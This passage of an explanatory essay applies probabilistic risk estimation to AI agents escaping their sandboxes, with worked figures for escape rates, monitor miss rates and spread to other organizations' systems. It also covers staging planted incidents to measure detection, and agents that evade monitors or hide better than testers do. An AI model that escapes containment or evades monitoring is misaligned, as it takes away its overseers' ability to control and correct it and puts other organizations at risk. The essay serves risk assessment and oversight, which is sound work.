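A developer could do the same for an agent that escapes. Suppose its records show that agents get out of their sandboxes 12 times a year. Monitors miss one escape in four, and a third of the agents they miss reach another organization's systems. That makes one serious incident a year. If one such incident in 100 would become a catastrophe, the rate is one catastrophe per century. The developer can measure every input except the last within a few years, and it can see which control would reduce the total most.

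The last figure is still a guess, so the reply only partly answers the skeptic. The steps may also share causes, as layers of safeguards can. An agent capable enough to escape a good sandbox may also be unusually good at avoiding monitors, and multiplying the average probabilities would then understate the risk.

A fall in near misses is also ambiguous. Agents may be behaving better, or monitors may be detecting less, as in Google's training run with the misplaced penalty. Planted incidents can help distinguish these explanations. If a security team stages 50 unauthorized connections and the monitors catch 40, the detection rate is about 80%. Eight real detections in the same period would then suggest about ten real incidents, two of them undetected. This estimate is too low if real agents hide better than the security team does.

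Aircraft engineers can collect evidence on one design over decades of flying, while AI developers replace their models within months. A good record for one model is therefore only weak evidence about the next. Developers can replay old near misses on each new model, as OpenAI did with its simulation of the ExploitGym test, but this helps only with failures that someone has already noticed and recorded.
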